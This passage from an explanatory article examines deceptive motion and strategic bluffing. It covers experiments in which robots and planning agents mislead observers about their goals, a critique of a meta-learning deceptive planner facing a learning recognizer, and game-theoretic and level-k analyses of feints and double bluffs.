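| 50% | 340 ms | 338 ms | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 347 ms | 332 ms | 6.5% | 2.0% |

Fakes slowed people down when they were rare but made no difference when they were as common as honest passes. When the player faked most of the time, people responded worse to honest passes than to fakes. That reversal was statistically significant for errors but fell just short of significance for reaction times. The pattern fits the last section's rule that a misleading first move stops working once half of those who make it are bluffing, though three rates of faking are too few to show exactly where the change happens.

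The students may not have relied mainly on the fake rates they had been given. They reacted faster when the correct response was the same one they had made the last time that player turned his or her head the same way. After Güldenpenning and colleagues allowed for this memory, the effect of the fake rate on reaction times was no longer significant, and its effect on errors shrank by 36 per cent. Much of what looks like knowledge of an opponent's habits may be memory of what happened last time.

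A deceiver can exploit this. Güldenpenning and colleagues suggest that the most misleading move is to repeat the previous head movement and change the direction of the pass, although they doubt that a player could plan this in a real game. The third viewer in the table above is misled in the same way. The comparison with robots is limited, because the students could see where the ball was going and answered in about a third of a second, whereas someone guessing where a robot is heading has time to think.

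### Twenty rounds with a robot that varies its paths

Ayub and colleagues wanted a robot that could keep deceiving people who had already seen everything it could do. They used a simulated mobile robot with two targets. While the robot moved, viewers moved an on-screen pad towards the target they expected. These pad movements were used to calculate an error score between 0 and 1, where guessing would give 0.5.

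Their first study, with 35 people, tested single tricks. On a first showing, exaggeration scored 0.75, switching between the targets 0.66 and ambiguity 0.60. When viewers saw the same trick five times, all three scores had fallen significantly by the last showing. This is easy to understand for exaggeration, but an ambiguous path doesn't reveal the target until it turns, however often a person has seen it. Viewers could only improve on the part before the turn by using some other clue, such as where the robot had gone the time before.

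For the second study, the researchers added a variant of each trick in which the robot doubles back to the other target at the last moment. They also added the straight path to the real target, which they thought might confuse people who had learned to expect a bluff. The program chose among four strategies (exaggeration, switching, ambiguity and the straight path), favouring those it had used least. Each strategy starts with a probability of one quarter. When the program uses one, half of that strategy's probability passes to those used less often. After three different strategies in three rounds, those three have a probability of 1/8 each and the fourth has 5/8. Once all four have been used, the probabilities return to one quarter.

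Thirty new participants played 20 rounds against this robot. Their average error stayed close to 0.5, starting at 0.57 and ending at 0.50. The robot left people guessing, which is about what an ambiguous path achieves in one round, but it didn't convince them of the wrong target, as exaggeration does the first time people see it.

The straight path gave the most surprising result. Viewers who saw it in the practice rounds had an error score of about 0.1. When it was mixed in with the tricks, the score was about 0.5, and over the 20 rounds it was no less misleading than exaggeration or ambiguity. Ayub and colleagues conclude that the way the robot chooses its strategy matters more in the long run than the strategy itself. The detours had made viewers doubt the direct route, so the robot could often take it without revealing its goal, a considerable advantage for a robot that needs to limit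 its steps.

A third study gave another 30 people a robot that chose among the same strategies at random, with equal probabilities. The two robots did about equally well for four rounds. From the fifth round on, the adaptive robot always had the higher error score.

It is hard to say why. Ayub and colleagues argue that random choice produces streaks and uneven totals, so viewers meet the same trick too often. But if the choices are independent, a streak does not help anyone predict the next path. The adaptive rule is easier to predict than random choice, at least for a viewer who knows the rule. After the robot has used three different strategies, the uncertainty about its next one is about 1.55 bits, compared with 2 bits if it chose uniformly among four. The viewers didn't know the rule and had only 20 rounds to discover it, so its predictability may not have hurt the robot. The two robots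 also faced different groups of students, which may explain some of the gap.

By the end, all the participants who had faced the adaptive robot said its movements were intentional. People are less sure after one encounter. In an earlier experiment by Dragan and colleagues, 12 people tried to grab the bottle that a robot arm was reaching for. After the arm had deceived them once, seven thought the deception was intentional. Two of the others attributed the motion to a programmer, and three thought the arm's mechanics required it to stretch out that way. Innocent explanations like these are harder to believe when the trick is repeated.

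### A recognizer that updates after every trip

Designers of deceptive planners have been slow to address this. Yammanuru and colleagues built their 2026 planner for an observer that never changes. In discussing future work, they acknowledge that an observer who repeatedly sees the same deceptive motion may learn to recognize it. They suggest the agent could respond by choosing unexpected decoys or switching from a decoy to ambiguity.

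Cao and colleagues studied an observer that learns. In their experiments, an agent makes 400 trips across a grid with large obstacles, each time to one of five candidate goals. The observer is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. It receives the agent's coordinates for the first 40 to 60 per cent of the path and returns a probability for each goal. The researchers first train it on shortest paths, so it begins as a naive observer. After every trip, it receives the whole path and the true goal and makes one small correction to its parameters. The agent learns what probabilities the observer had assigned. This gives the agent an unrealistic advantage, since a cash-transport firm, for example, is unlikely to know its enemies' estimates.

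The researchers repeated the whole series 100 times with different random seeds, on maps of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares. They compared their method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), with four other agents. One goes to its goal without trying to deceive. Two existing planners, AM and DEAM, try to keep the true goal hard to distinguish from the others. The fourth, the "naive agent", adjusts its behaviour after each trip according to the probabilities it receives.

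AM did well at first because the recognizer had not yet encountered a deceptive path. AM then kept to much the same route, and the probability the recognizer assigned to the true goal rose steadily. By the last trip, the recognizer identified every comparison agent's goal early in the path. Over the whole series, the recognizer assigned the lowest probability to the true goal when observing DeMP, whose paths were slightly longer than the other agents'.

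The naive agent did worse than one might expect, given that it learns too. Cao and colleagues blame what they call adaptation lag. After trip 10, the agent adjusts its behaviour to mislead the recognizer it has just faced. But the recognizer has also learned from trip 10, so on trip 11 it is no longer the one the agent prepared for. This repeats on every later trip, and the shortfall builds up. The agent's paths also stayed close to one another, which made them easy to learn.

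### Getting ahead of the observer

DeMP makes two kinds of adjustment. After each trip, it changes the parameters of the agent's policy, θ, in the direction that reduces a loss L:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α · ∇L(θₖ)

The loss is lower when the path is short, when the recognizer gave the true goal a low probability, and when its probabilities were nearly even across the five goals. So far this resembles what the naive agent does.

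The second adjustment comes after every M trips, with M = 2 in the main experiments. DeMP goes back to the parameters with which the block of trips began, θ₀, and asks how they should have been different for the agent to end up in a better position after M rounds of adjustment:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − β · ∇L(θ_M), with the gradient taken with respect to θ₀

The next block starts from the improved θ₀. The aim is a starting policy that needs only a few small corrections to keep up with the recognizer. The idea comes from meta-learning, in which a system learns starting parameters that it can quickly adapt to a new task, except that here the opponent changes rather than the task.

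Cao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the second adjustment lets the agent anticipate the observer. A change in θ₀ affects the later loss in two ways. It changes the agent's policy after adaptation, and it changes the path the recognizer learns from, and therefore the recognizer the agent will meet next. An agent that took the second effect into account would avoid paths from which the recognizer could learn something useful.

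However, the experiments may not contain this effect. To calculate it, the agent would need a second-order derivative that describes how the recognizer's correction depends on the path. Cao and colleagues say in their appendix that they left out second-order terms to save memory and computing time. The agent also receives only the recognizer's output, which does not show how the recognizer's parameters will change. The proof covers the case M = 1, where DeMP performed about as badly as the naive agent in the paper's own test.

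A simpler explanation is that DeMP keeps changing its route. In Cao and colleagues' heat maps, AM follows one fixed path, while DeMP's paths spread over more of the map as the trips go on. A recognizer that has learned to associate one corridor with one goal is less useful when the agent takes another corridor. If variety is what matters, an agent that picked at random from a set of different deceptive paths, as the robot did in the studies by Ayub and colleagues, might do nearly as well without meta-learning. None of the four comparison agents chooses its paths this way.

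### Learning the trick or learning the destination

AM declined even though it is built to be ambiguous, and ambiguity held up in the six-round study with people. This may be partly because AM is ambiguous only to an observer that expects efficient movement. If AM takes a different route for each goal, a recognizer can learn which route belongs to which goal, as in a replay attack.

But the recognizer could also have simply learned which goal the deceiver usually chooses. Suppose an ambiguous deceiver on the two-goal grid walks straight up the middle on every trip and always turns right to B at the end. An observer that ignores the path and only counts destinations, starting from one imaginary trip to each goal, gives B a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n trips. After ten trips that is 0.92, although the path has revealed nothing, and no other path would lower it as long as the deceiver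 always goes to B.

Whether this happened depends on how often the true goal changed, and the appendix gives two different accounts. One sentence says the true goal is drawn at random from the five at the start of each episode. The same paragraph then says that each map has five combinations of start and goal, and that one of them is drawn at the start of the experiment. The description of the agent fits the second account better, because the policy's only input is the agent's current coordinates, which would not show that the goal had changed between episodes.

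If the goal was fixed for all 400 trips, the recognizer received the same correct answer every time. The rising curves for AM, DEAM and the naive agent would then reflect some mixture of learning the deceiver's habits and memorizing the goal. DeMP's results suggest that the recognizer did more than memorize. If it had only settled on one goal, it would have defeated DeMP as well, but the probability it gave DeMP's goal stayed comparatively low. The experiment can't separate the two effects any further. A fair test would change the goal between trips, or add a second observer that sees only past destinations and measure how much the LSTM improves on it.

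The paper is also inconsistent about where the learning agents start. In the discussion of results, Cao and colleagues write that DeMP and the naive agent begin from the same "honest initialization". In the method section and the appendix, both begin by imitating AM, and the appendix specifies about 10,000 AM paths for DeMP's training. The second account fits the results better, since DeMP was ahead throughout and a recognizer trained on shortest paths should have had little trouble with an agent that started out honest. It also makes DeMP's achievement more modest, because DeMP then had to preserve and vary a deception that somebody else had designed rather than invent one.

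### A pursuer that acts on the guess

In another test, pirates try to intercept the agent on a 49-by-49 map crowded with obstacles. They start at random positions, move at the agent's speed, and take the shortest route to whichever goal the recognizer ranks as most likely. Cao and colleagues took versions of the agents and recognizers from after 50, 200 and 400 trips, stopped them from learning further, and ran 100 trials for each combination.

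Capture rates rose with the number of earlier trips for every method, including DeMP. DeMP's rate was lowest at each stage and rose most slowly. On this measure, DeMP delays the deception's failure but does not prevent it, a weaker result than the "sustained deception" the authors claim.

The two measures can diverge because a pirate only needs to know which goal the recognizer ranks first. If the recognizer gives the true goal 24 per cent and four other goals 19 per cent each, it looks almost completely uncertain, but the pirate still goes to the right place. DeMP's loss function rewards even probabilities, so small differences like this could decide many of the chases. A pirate heading for the wrong goal may also run into the agent on the way.

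The recognizer was an easy opponent in one respect, because it learned from where earlier paths had led without accounting for an agent that would change its path in response to that learning.

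## How does the regress of bluff and double bluff work, and does it end?

An observer that allowed for such a change would have to work out what the deceiver expects it to conclude. A deceiver facing that observer would have to work out what the observer expects it to do. Each side's best plan depends on predicting the other's, and it isn't obvious where the predictions should stop. The two-goal grid is small enough to follow the whole chain of predictions.

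The deceiver is bound for A or B with equal probability, and only the deceiver knows which. It can go straight to its goal in 9 steps, or feint by walking three steps towards the other goal first and arrive in 15. The observer watches the first three steps and then has to commit to a guess, say by sending its guards to one of the goals. It can trust the path and guess the goal the path points to, or distrust the path and guess the other one. A correct guess adds the equivalent of 12 steps to the deceiver's total, and a wrong guess adds nothing. The table gives this total, which the observer wants to be as high as possible.

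| | Observer trusts | Observer distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver goes straight | 21 | 9 |
| Deceiver feints | 15 | 27 |

The game leaves out the ambiguous walk up the middle because a path that points to neither goal gives the observer nothing to trust or distrust.

### Four steps and back again

Game theorists call the strategy that does best against one given strategy of the other side a best response. Starting from an observer that trusts, the best responses run as follows:

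1. If the observer trusts, going straight costs 21 and feinting costs 15, so the deceiver feints.
2. If the deceiver feints, trusting lets it off with 15 and distrusting makes it pay 27, so the observer distrusts.
3. If the observer distrusts, a feint costs 27 and the straight route only 9, so the deceiver goes straight.
4. If the deceiver goes straight, trusting raises its cost from 9 to 21, so the observer trusts, and the chain is back where it began.

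Level-k reasoning turns this chain into a model of how people think. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, survey the economic research on it. A player at level 0 behaves naively. A player at level 1 best-responds to level 0, a player at level 2 to level 1, and so on. If level 0 means an honest deceiver and a trusting observer, the ladder on the grid looks like this:

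| Level | Deceiver | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes straight | Trusts |
| 1 | Feints | Trusts |
| 2 | Feints | Distrusts |
| 3 | Goes straight | Distrusts |
| 4 | Goes straight | Trusts |

Level 4 repeats level 0, so the pattern starts again. The exaggerating planners from the first section are level-1 deceivers, and the informed observer who infers the goal that an exaggerated path points away from is at level 2.

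The level-3 deceiver, or double bluffer, expects the observer to infer the opposite of what its path suggests, so it walks directly to its goal. It crosses the same nine squares as a level-0 deceiver, which doesn't consider being watched, so no observer could distinguish the two by their paths. However long the regress runs, it produces only two routes, the direct one and the bluff, and each further level only lengthens the reasoning for choosing between them.

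Crawford and colleagues find a double bluff in the Chinese historical novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the rough Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits in ambush there. Cao Cao knows the maxim that a show of force is a sign of weakness, so he takes the Huarong Road and walks into the ambush. Their survey classes Cao Cao's reasoning as level 2 and Kongming's as level 3.

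Thinking further ahead helps only if the opponent reasons at exactly the level one expects. Crawford and colleagues remark that being too clever in this model can be as harmful as not being clever enough. For example, when a level-3 deceiver meets a level-1 observer, it goes straight to its goal and the observer believes it. The deceiver incurs a cost of 21, compared with 15 for a simple feint.

The feint is the riskiest choice. It is the right choice against a trusting observer, but its cost is 27 against the observer that responds best to it. An honest agent's cost is at most 21, because the observer's most damaging response to an honest path is to believe it. A deception designed for a trusting observer can therefore leave the agent worse off than honesty would have, here by the six steps of the detour.

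If both sides climb one level per trip, the deceiver's costs run 21, 15, 27, 9 and then repeat, for an average of 18. Two learners who each adapt to the other's last move would cycle the same way. But an observer who spotted the deceiver's pattern could guess right every time and raise the average to 24.

### Tossing a coin

The deceiver can avoid having a pattern by choosing at random. Let f be the probability that it feints. Its expected cost is then:

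- 21(1 − f) + 15f = 21 − 6f if the observer trusts
- 9(1 − f) + 27f = 9 + 18f if the observer distrusts

These are equal when f = 1/2, which is also where the observer's best guess flipped in the mixed population of honest agents and bluffers.

The observer can also randomize so that the deceiver does equally well by going straight or feinting. If the observer trusts with probability t, the deceiver's average loss is 9 + 12t when it goes straight and 27 − 12t when it feints. Both equal 18 when t = 3/4. In the game's only equilibrium, the deceiver feints half the time and the observer trusts three-quarters of the time, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

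The observer trusts more often than not because the detour adds so much to the deceiver's losses. If the observer tossed a fair coin to decide whether to trust, the deceiver would lose 15 by going straight and 21 by feinting. No deceiver would then feint, so the observer would guess wrong whenever it distrusted.

In equilibrium, the average trip takes 12 steps, and the observer guesses right half the time, which adds an average penalty equal to 6 steps. Compared with never deceiving, the deceiver saves the equivalent of three steps, half of what a feint saves against an observer who always trusts.

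If a correct guess costs the deceiver c, the two routes have the same expected cost when t = 1/2 + 3/c, and that cost is 12 + c/2.

| Cost of a correct guess | Probability of a feint | Probability of trust | Deceiver's expected cost | Cost of never feinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 16 | 17 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 18 | 21 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 24 | 33 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 42 | 69 |

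If a correct guess adds less than 6 to the deceiver's loss, the deceiver never gains by feinting. Its loss from a feint is at least 15 even when the feint works, while its loss from an honest trip is less than 15 even when the observer guesses right. The deceiver therefore goes straight to its goal whatever it expects the observer to do. An observer that knows this can trust the path, so the regress ends after two steps of reasoning.

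Above that threshold, the deceiver feints with probability one half however high the stakes are, and only the observer's behaviour changes. This is a known oddity of equilibria in which players randomize, because each side's probabilities have to balance the other side's payoffs. Crawford and colleagues describe experiments with similar games in which a player tends to choose an option more often when it becomes more attractive to them, though in equilibrium their own probabilities would stay the same. By analogy, people playing the deceiver on the grid would probably feint on fewer than half their trips, because a feint takes six extra steps.

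### When the view is blurred

The observer on the grid sees every step. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) studies an observer whose view is less certain. An attacker divides its resources between two places. In the simplest case, only one place, the real target, matters. The defender receives a signal that points to one of the places, then divides its own resources, which equal the attacker's in total. The attacker's payoff is the share of its resources at the real target minus the defender's share there.

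Hendricks and McAfee classify signals by comparing x, the share of forces the attacker sends to the real target, with p(x), the probability that the signal points there. The dividing line is p(x) = x. Suppose the attacker sends 80 per cent of its forces to the real target. They call the signal noisy if it points there less than 80 per cent of the time and is similarly blurred when the forces are split differently. If it points there more than 80 per cent of the time, they call it revealing.

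With a noisy signal, the attacker always diverts some of its forces but never as much as half. A small diversion is enough to confuse the defender, and the attacker doesn't need to randomize. With a revealing signal, a small diversion achieves very little. A large one works only if the attacker doesn't use it every time, because a defender who knows that the larger force always goes to the decoy will defend the other place. The attacker therefore randomizes between sending everything to the real target and sending more than half to the decoy.

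Their formula for the defender has the same form as the one for trust on the grid. If x₁ is the share left at the real target during a feint, the share of the defender's resources that goes to the place the signal points to is:

1/2 + (1 − x₁) / (2 · (1 − p(x₁)))

Here 1 − x₁ is what the attacker gives up by feinting, and 1 − p(x₁) is the probability that the feint produces a false signal. On the grid, the same calculation is 1/2 + 6/(2 · 12), where the six-step detour is the loss and the 12 steps at stake are the possible gain. In the limit where the signal is almost perfect, the attacker has to divert about half its forces to produce a false one, and the defender commits three-quarters of its own to the place the signal indicates. The grid also gives three-quarters, because the loss from a feint there is also half the possible gain.

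The attacker does best when the defender's signal is extremely noisy, which gives the attacker a payoff of 1/2. The payoff falls to 0 at the line between noisy and revealing signals, but rises to 1/4 when the signal is almost perfect. Once signals are revealing, more precision helps the attacker because a smaller diversion is enough to produce the false signal. Hendricks and McAfee could prove that more noise always helps the attacker on the noisy side of the line, but only for a defender who is indifferent to risk.

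In an American football play called the naked bootleg, the blockers and running backs all go one way while the quarterback pretends to hand over the ball and then jogs the other way alone. The defenders can see where most of the players are going, and the play works because those players usually do have the ball. In the late 1870s, a group of Pennsylvania oil producers ordered fake surveys so that Standard Oil would not know where to block their 110-mile pipeline.

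Hendricks and McAfee's best-known example is Operation Fortitude, the Allied scheme to persuade Germany in 1944 that the invasion of France would come at Calais, not Normandy. The Allies invented an army group under General Patton, with plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks and heavy radio traffic. Nineteen German divisions stayed near Calais after the landings. Hendricks and McAfee class this as the noisy case, in which the diversion is small. That fits the rubber landing craft but fits the bombing less well, since Hendricks and McAfee themselves report that the Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy.

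The resources a feint uses also determine whether the defender should take it into account. If the defender ignored the signal, diverting forces would be pure waste, so the attacker would stop doing it. The signal would then be accurate, and the defender would want to follow it again. This reasoning doesn't apply to messages that take no resources to send. Rostobaya and colleagues similarly say that game theorists have studied deception mainly in cybersecurity, where false signals take little effort to send. A moving agent uses extra energy and travels farther to deceive, so its problem is closer to Hendricks and McAfee's, though finding an equilibrium is much harder on a full-sized map than in a two-by-two table.

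### Why would anyone play the equilibrium?

Rationality alone doesn't lead two players to the equilibrium. On the grid where a correct guess is worth 12, a deceiver can justify a feint by expecting trust. The observer would trust if it expected honesty, the deceiver would be honest if it expected distrust, and the observer would distrust if it expected a feint. This loop can repeat forever, and Crawford and colleagues call it a "helix" of beliefs. It can justify either choice for either player, even if both are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on without limit.

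*Rationality and knowledge in game theory* explains that common knowledge that everyone is rational is equivalent to repeatedly deleting strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. When the penalty for being guessed correctly is less than 6, this procedure deletes the feint and then distrust, leaving one answer. When the penalty is 12, it deletes nothing.

Something else has to determine the players' beliefs. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that two players' beliefs about each other's choices form a Nash equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects it to do.

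The last condition rules out all but one pair of beliefs. Suppose the deceiver thinks the observer will trust with probability 0.7. Going straight then has an expected cost of 17.4 and feinting 18.6, so a rational deceiver goes straight. An observer who knows that the deceiver believes this will expect an honest path and will certainly trust it. A deceiver who knows what the observer expects can then no longer think the probability of trust is 0.7. Both can keep their beliefs after learning the other's only if the deceiver assigns probability 3/4 to trust and the observer assigns probability 1/2 to a feint.

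Aumann and Brandenburger also answer an old complaint about equilibria of this kind. When the deceiver feints exactly half the time, the observer does equally well whatever it does, so it has no reason to trust with probability 3/4 rather than 0.6 or 1. They interpret the 3/4 as the deceiver's uncertainty about what the observer will do. Neither player has to randomize, and the observer may already have made up its mind.

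But it is hard to know an enemy's beliefs. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, gives two justifications for expecting an equilibrium: players may learn to reach one by playing similar games many times, or they may reason their way to one in a game they have never played. He considers learning much the stronger justification, and wrote in *Deceived while Rational?* (2019) that with enough repetition under unchanging conditions "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium". Reasoning is less reliable because people who can follow the argument may still doubt that their opponents can. He also thinks economists overestimate how often real situations have precedents close enough for players to learn an equilibrium. A firm whose trucks cross the same city every day may have such precedents, but a convoy that makes one trip probably doesn't.

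Level-k models need no such agreement between the players. Each player takes a naive starting point, works through a few best responses and stops. Crawford and colleagues believe that people stop early mainly because they expect others to do the same, and less because they can't go further, though they say the evidence isn't conclusive. They have found plenty of characters in novels and folk wisdom who reason two or three levels deep, and one in a spy novel who plausibly reaches four, but none who reasons his way to an equilibrium.

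The model still relies on an assumption about where reasoning stops. A level-2 player believes that everybody else is at level 1. If it allowed for other level-2 players, it would have to predict players who were predicting it, which would bring back the circular reasoning the model was meant to avoid.

The choice of level-0 behaviour also matters. For games without messages, researchers usually assume that level 0 picks at random. Against an observer that guesses at random, the deceiver's best response on the grid is to go straight, at 15 against 21. A level-2 observer then trusts the path, and the first deceiver to feint is at level 3. So whether a low-level deceiver bluffs depends on what it assumes a level-0 observer would do. For messages, Crawford and colleagues start instead with a truthful sender and a receiver who believes what it hears. A path is somewhere between the two, because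 it carries no words but has an obvious face value. Most people in the robot studies took it at face value the first time, which favours a ladder that starts with trust.

Level-k and equilibrium models can make quite different predictions. As an illustration, Crawford and colleagues use a population with 50 per cent of players at level 1, 30 per cent at level 2 and 20 per cent at level 3. If both sides of the grid game have that mixture and the ladder starts with trust, 80 per cent of deceivers feint and 50 per cent of observers trust. In equilibrium, 50 per cent of deceivers feint and 75 per cent of observers trust. Deceivers in this mixed population have an average loss of 19.8, although any one of them could have reduced it to 15 by going straight.

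The objections to equilibrium apply mainly to its use as a prediction. As advice to a deceiver, it needs far fewer assumptions. A deceiver that feints on the toss of a fair coin has an expected loss of 18 whether the observer trusts, (21 + 15)/2, or distrusts, (9 + 27)/2. The expected loss is the same against any mixture of the two, so the deceiver doesn't need to predict what the observer will do. Nor does it need to know the exact penalty for a correct guess, as long as it is above 6. However, it gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent, which would reduce its loss by 3 against an observer who always trusts and by 9 against one who always distrusts.

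### Mortals and sophisticated players

A deceiver who wants those gains has to guess how other people reason. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) analyzes what happens when some players stop at a low level of reasoning and others know it. Its main example is again the Normandy landings, simplified to a game in which the Allies send a message about where they will attack, then choose where to attack while the Germans choose where to defend. The message has no direct effect on payoffs. The Allies gain more from attacking an undefended Calais than an undefended Normandy.

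Standard theory can't explain why the Germans were fooled by something so easy to fake. The two sides' interests are directly opposed, so any message that helped the Germans would hurt the Allies, who would do better to send one that gave them no information. In equilibrium, the Germans therefore ignore the message. The theory also can't explain why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't pretend to aim at Normandy and attack Calais.

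Crawford answers this by assuming each side has two types of player. "Mortal" players reason at some fixed low level. Mortal Germans believe either the message or its opposite. Mortal Allies all attack Calais because they expect their message to keep the Germans away from it, and they differ only in whether they think a lie or the truth will do so. "Sophisticated" players know how common each type is and play an equilibrium among themselves that takes the mortals into account.

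If sophisticated players are common on both sides, they cancel out the mortals' mistakes. The result is the same as if nobody had sent a message, and mortals do as well as sophisticated players.

If sophisticated players are less common, sophisticated Germans always defend Calais, because most of the Allies they might face are mortals heading there. Sophisticated Allies know that no message will change this, so they send whichever message fools the more common type of mortal German, then attack Normandy. The sophisticated Germans lose to sophisticated Allies, but they accept that risk in order to stop all the mortal ones.

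An example with invented numbers shows why Normandy can be the better target. Suppose half the Germans believe messages, 40 per cent invert them and 10 per cent are sophisticated. Pretending to aim at Calais and landing in Normandy works against the believers and the sophisticated players, so it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Pretending to aim at Normandy and landing at Calais works only against the believers, so it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If a defended landing is worth nothing, Normandy is the better choice as long as Calais is worth less than 1.2 times as much. The explanation therefore depends on Calais being only slightly more valuable, or on a fair number of German commanders being hard to fool. Crawford says the real history was much more complicated.

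The same method works on the grid. Suppose every deceiver is sophisticated, while 60 per cent of observers always trust, 10 per cent always distrust and 30 per cent are sophisticated. If the sophisticated observers trust half the time, the overall rate of trust is 75 per cent. The deceiver's loss is then 18, and it gains nothing from the simpler observers.

If 80 per cent of observers always trust and the other 20 per cent are sophisticated, the rate of trust can't fall below 80 per cent, so the deceiver feints every time and incurs a loss of 17.4. The sophisticated observers always distrust and catch every feint they see, but there are too few of them to protect the rest.

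If most deceivers are level-1 feinters, sophisticated observers will distrust everybody. A sophisticated deceiver who expects to meet such an observer can then go straight to its goal in 9 steps, the shortest trip in the game. The observer will mistake the direct approach for a feint, as the Germans did when the Allies landed in Normandy.

In Crawford's model, sophisticated players do better than mortals while they are rare, but they lose this advantage once they are common enough to cancel out the mortals' mistakes. Both types can therefore survive in the long run. How much a deceiver can gain by bluffing then depends on how many observers stop at each level of reasoning, and experimenters have tried to measure those proportions directly.

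## How many steps ahead do people and machines reason, and what does suspicion cost?

Much of the evidence comes from a guessing game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, with an average of 50, picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium. In experiments the average is typically between 20 and 35, so a player who reasons all the way to 0 usually loses. If the same group keeps playing, the average moves close to 0.

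Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, used results like these to estimate how many steps people think ahead. In their model, players at step 0 choose at random. A player at step k assumes that everyone else is at some lower step and picks the best response to that mixture, whereas a level-k player expects all opponents to be exactly one level down. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution:

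f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. The ratio of f(k) to f(k − 1) is τ/k, so each further step is rarer relative to the one before. Camerer and colleagues chose this shape because every extra step puts more strain on working memory. A player at step k believes that the share of opponents at a lower step h is:

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

Players therefore know the relative numbers of people who think fewer steps ahead than they do, but overlook everyone who thinks as many steps ahead or more. If τ is 1.5, a step-2 player in the beauty contest expects two random guessers for every three people who pick 33. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and picks 27.

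Across 24 sets of beauty contest data, the estimates of τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.3. Another 60 estimates from other kinds of games had a median of 1.55, with the middle half between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new game, but the estimates differed a lot between groups. They were 1.0 for a sample of chief executives, 1.1 for 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists.

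They also mention unpublished data from signalling games, in which one player's action may reveal something that only that player knows. The estimate for those games was below 1, perhaps because working out what an action reveals takes extra effort. Guessing a goal from a path is a task of this kind, so 1.5 may be too high an estimate for it.

### Half a step makes the difference

On the two-goal grid, where a correct guess costs the deceiver 12, the model gives a definite prediction once step 0 has a definition. As on the level-k ladder, let step-0 deceivers go straight and step-0 observers trust the path. Research on lying supports this starting point. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* summarizes work which holds that people assume others tell the truth and are generally poor at detecting deception. With τ at 1.5, the players behave like this:

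| Steps of thinking | Share of players | Deceiver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Goes straight | Trusts |
| 1 | 33% | Feints | Trusts |
| 2 | 25% | Feints | Distrusts |
| 3 | 13% | Goes straight | Distrusts |
| 4 or more | 7% | Goes straight | Distrusts |

The level-k ladder returned to its starting point at level 4, but in this one the best response eventually stops changing, because each further step adds so few players to the imagined mixture. Overall, 59 per cent of deceivers feint and 56 per cent of observers trust. Against those observers, a feint costs 20.3 on average and the direct route 15.7, so most deceivers choose the worse option.

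If τ falls to 0.9, the share of deceivers who feint is again 59 per cent, but 94 per cent of observers trust, because those at step 2 now expect more honest travellers than bluffers. A deceiver expects to lose 15.8 by feinting and 20.2 by taking the direct route, so feinting becomes the better choice. The two averages differ by little more than half a step, and estimates from real groups vary by more than that. A deceiver who doesn't know which crowd is watching can choose by coin toss and expect to lose 18 against either.

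How step-0 players behave matters just as much. If they choose at random, as Camerer and colleagues assume, and τ is 1.5, no deceiver at step 1 or higher feints. Only half of the step-0 deceivers do, or about 11 per cent of all deceivers.

### Hiding where nobody would look

Hide-and-seek experiments show how people reason when one side wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In the 1990s, Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller told players that an opponent had hidden a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A. The seeker could open one box. In equilibrium both sides choose at random, and the seeker finds the prize a quarter of the time. The players chose as follows:

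| | A (left end) | B | A (middle) | A (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| 62 seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

Both sides chose the middle A most often, and seekers chose it even more often than hiders did. A randomly chosen seeker would find a randomly chosen hider's prize 32 per cent of the time. The hiders could have kept that to 25 per cent by picking a box at random.

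Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, explain the pattern with a level-k model in which level-0 players favour whatever stands out. In the version that fits the data, the two ends stand out most, then B, and the middle A least. A level-1 hider expects the seeker to choose something noticeable, so hides in the middle A. A level-1 seeker looks at one of the ends. A level-2 seeker expects the hider to be in the middle A and opens it, while a level-2 hider avoids the ends and picks either B or the middle A. A level-3 seeker looks in one of those two boxes. Hiders at levels 1 and 2 and seekers at levels 2 and 3 can therefore all choose the middle A. Crawford and Iriberri estimate somewhat more players at the higher levels than in other games, which makes the middle A more popular with seekers.

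The explanation depends heavily on what stands out to a level-0 player. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured this in four experiments and found that the model didn't explain the choices with any of the measurements. Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied to a related criticism, that the model doesn't carry over to other games. The original paper offers some evidence that it does. Crawford and Iriberri used their estimates to predict first choices in an experiment with a different game, and predicted them better than with any of the four alternative models they tried.

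The hiders' mistake is clear from the choices alone, whatever the right explanation. A box that seems too dull to attract attention is a bad hiding place when seekers can choose it by the same reasoning.

### What each further level adds

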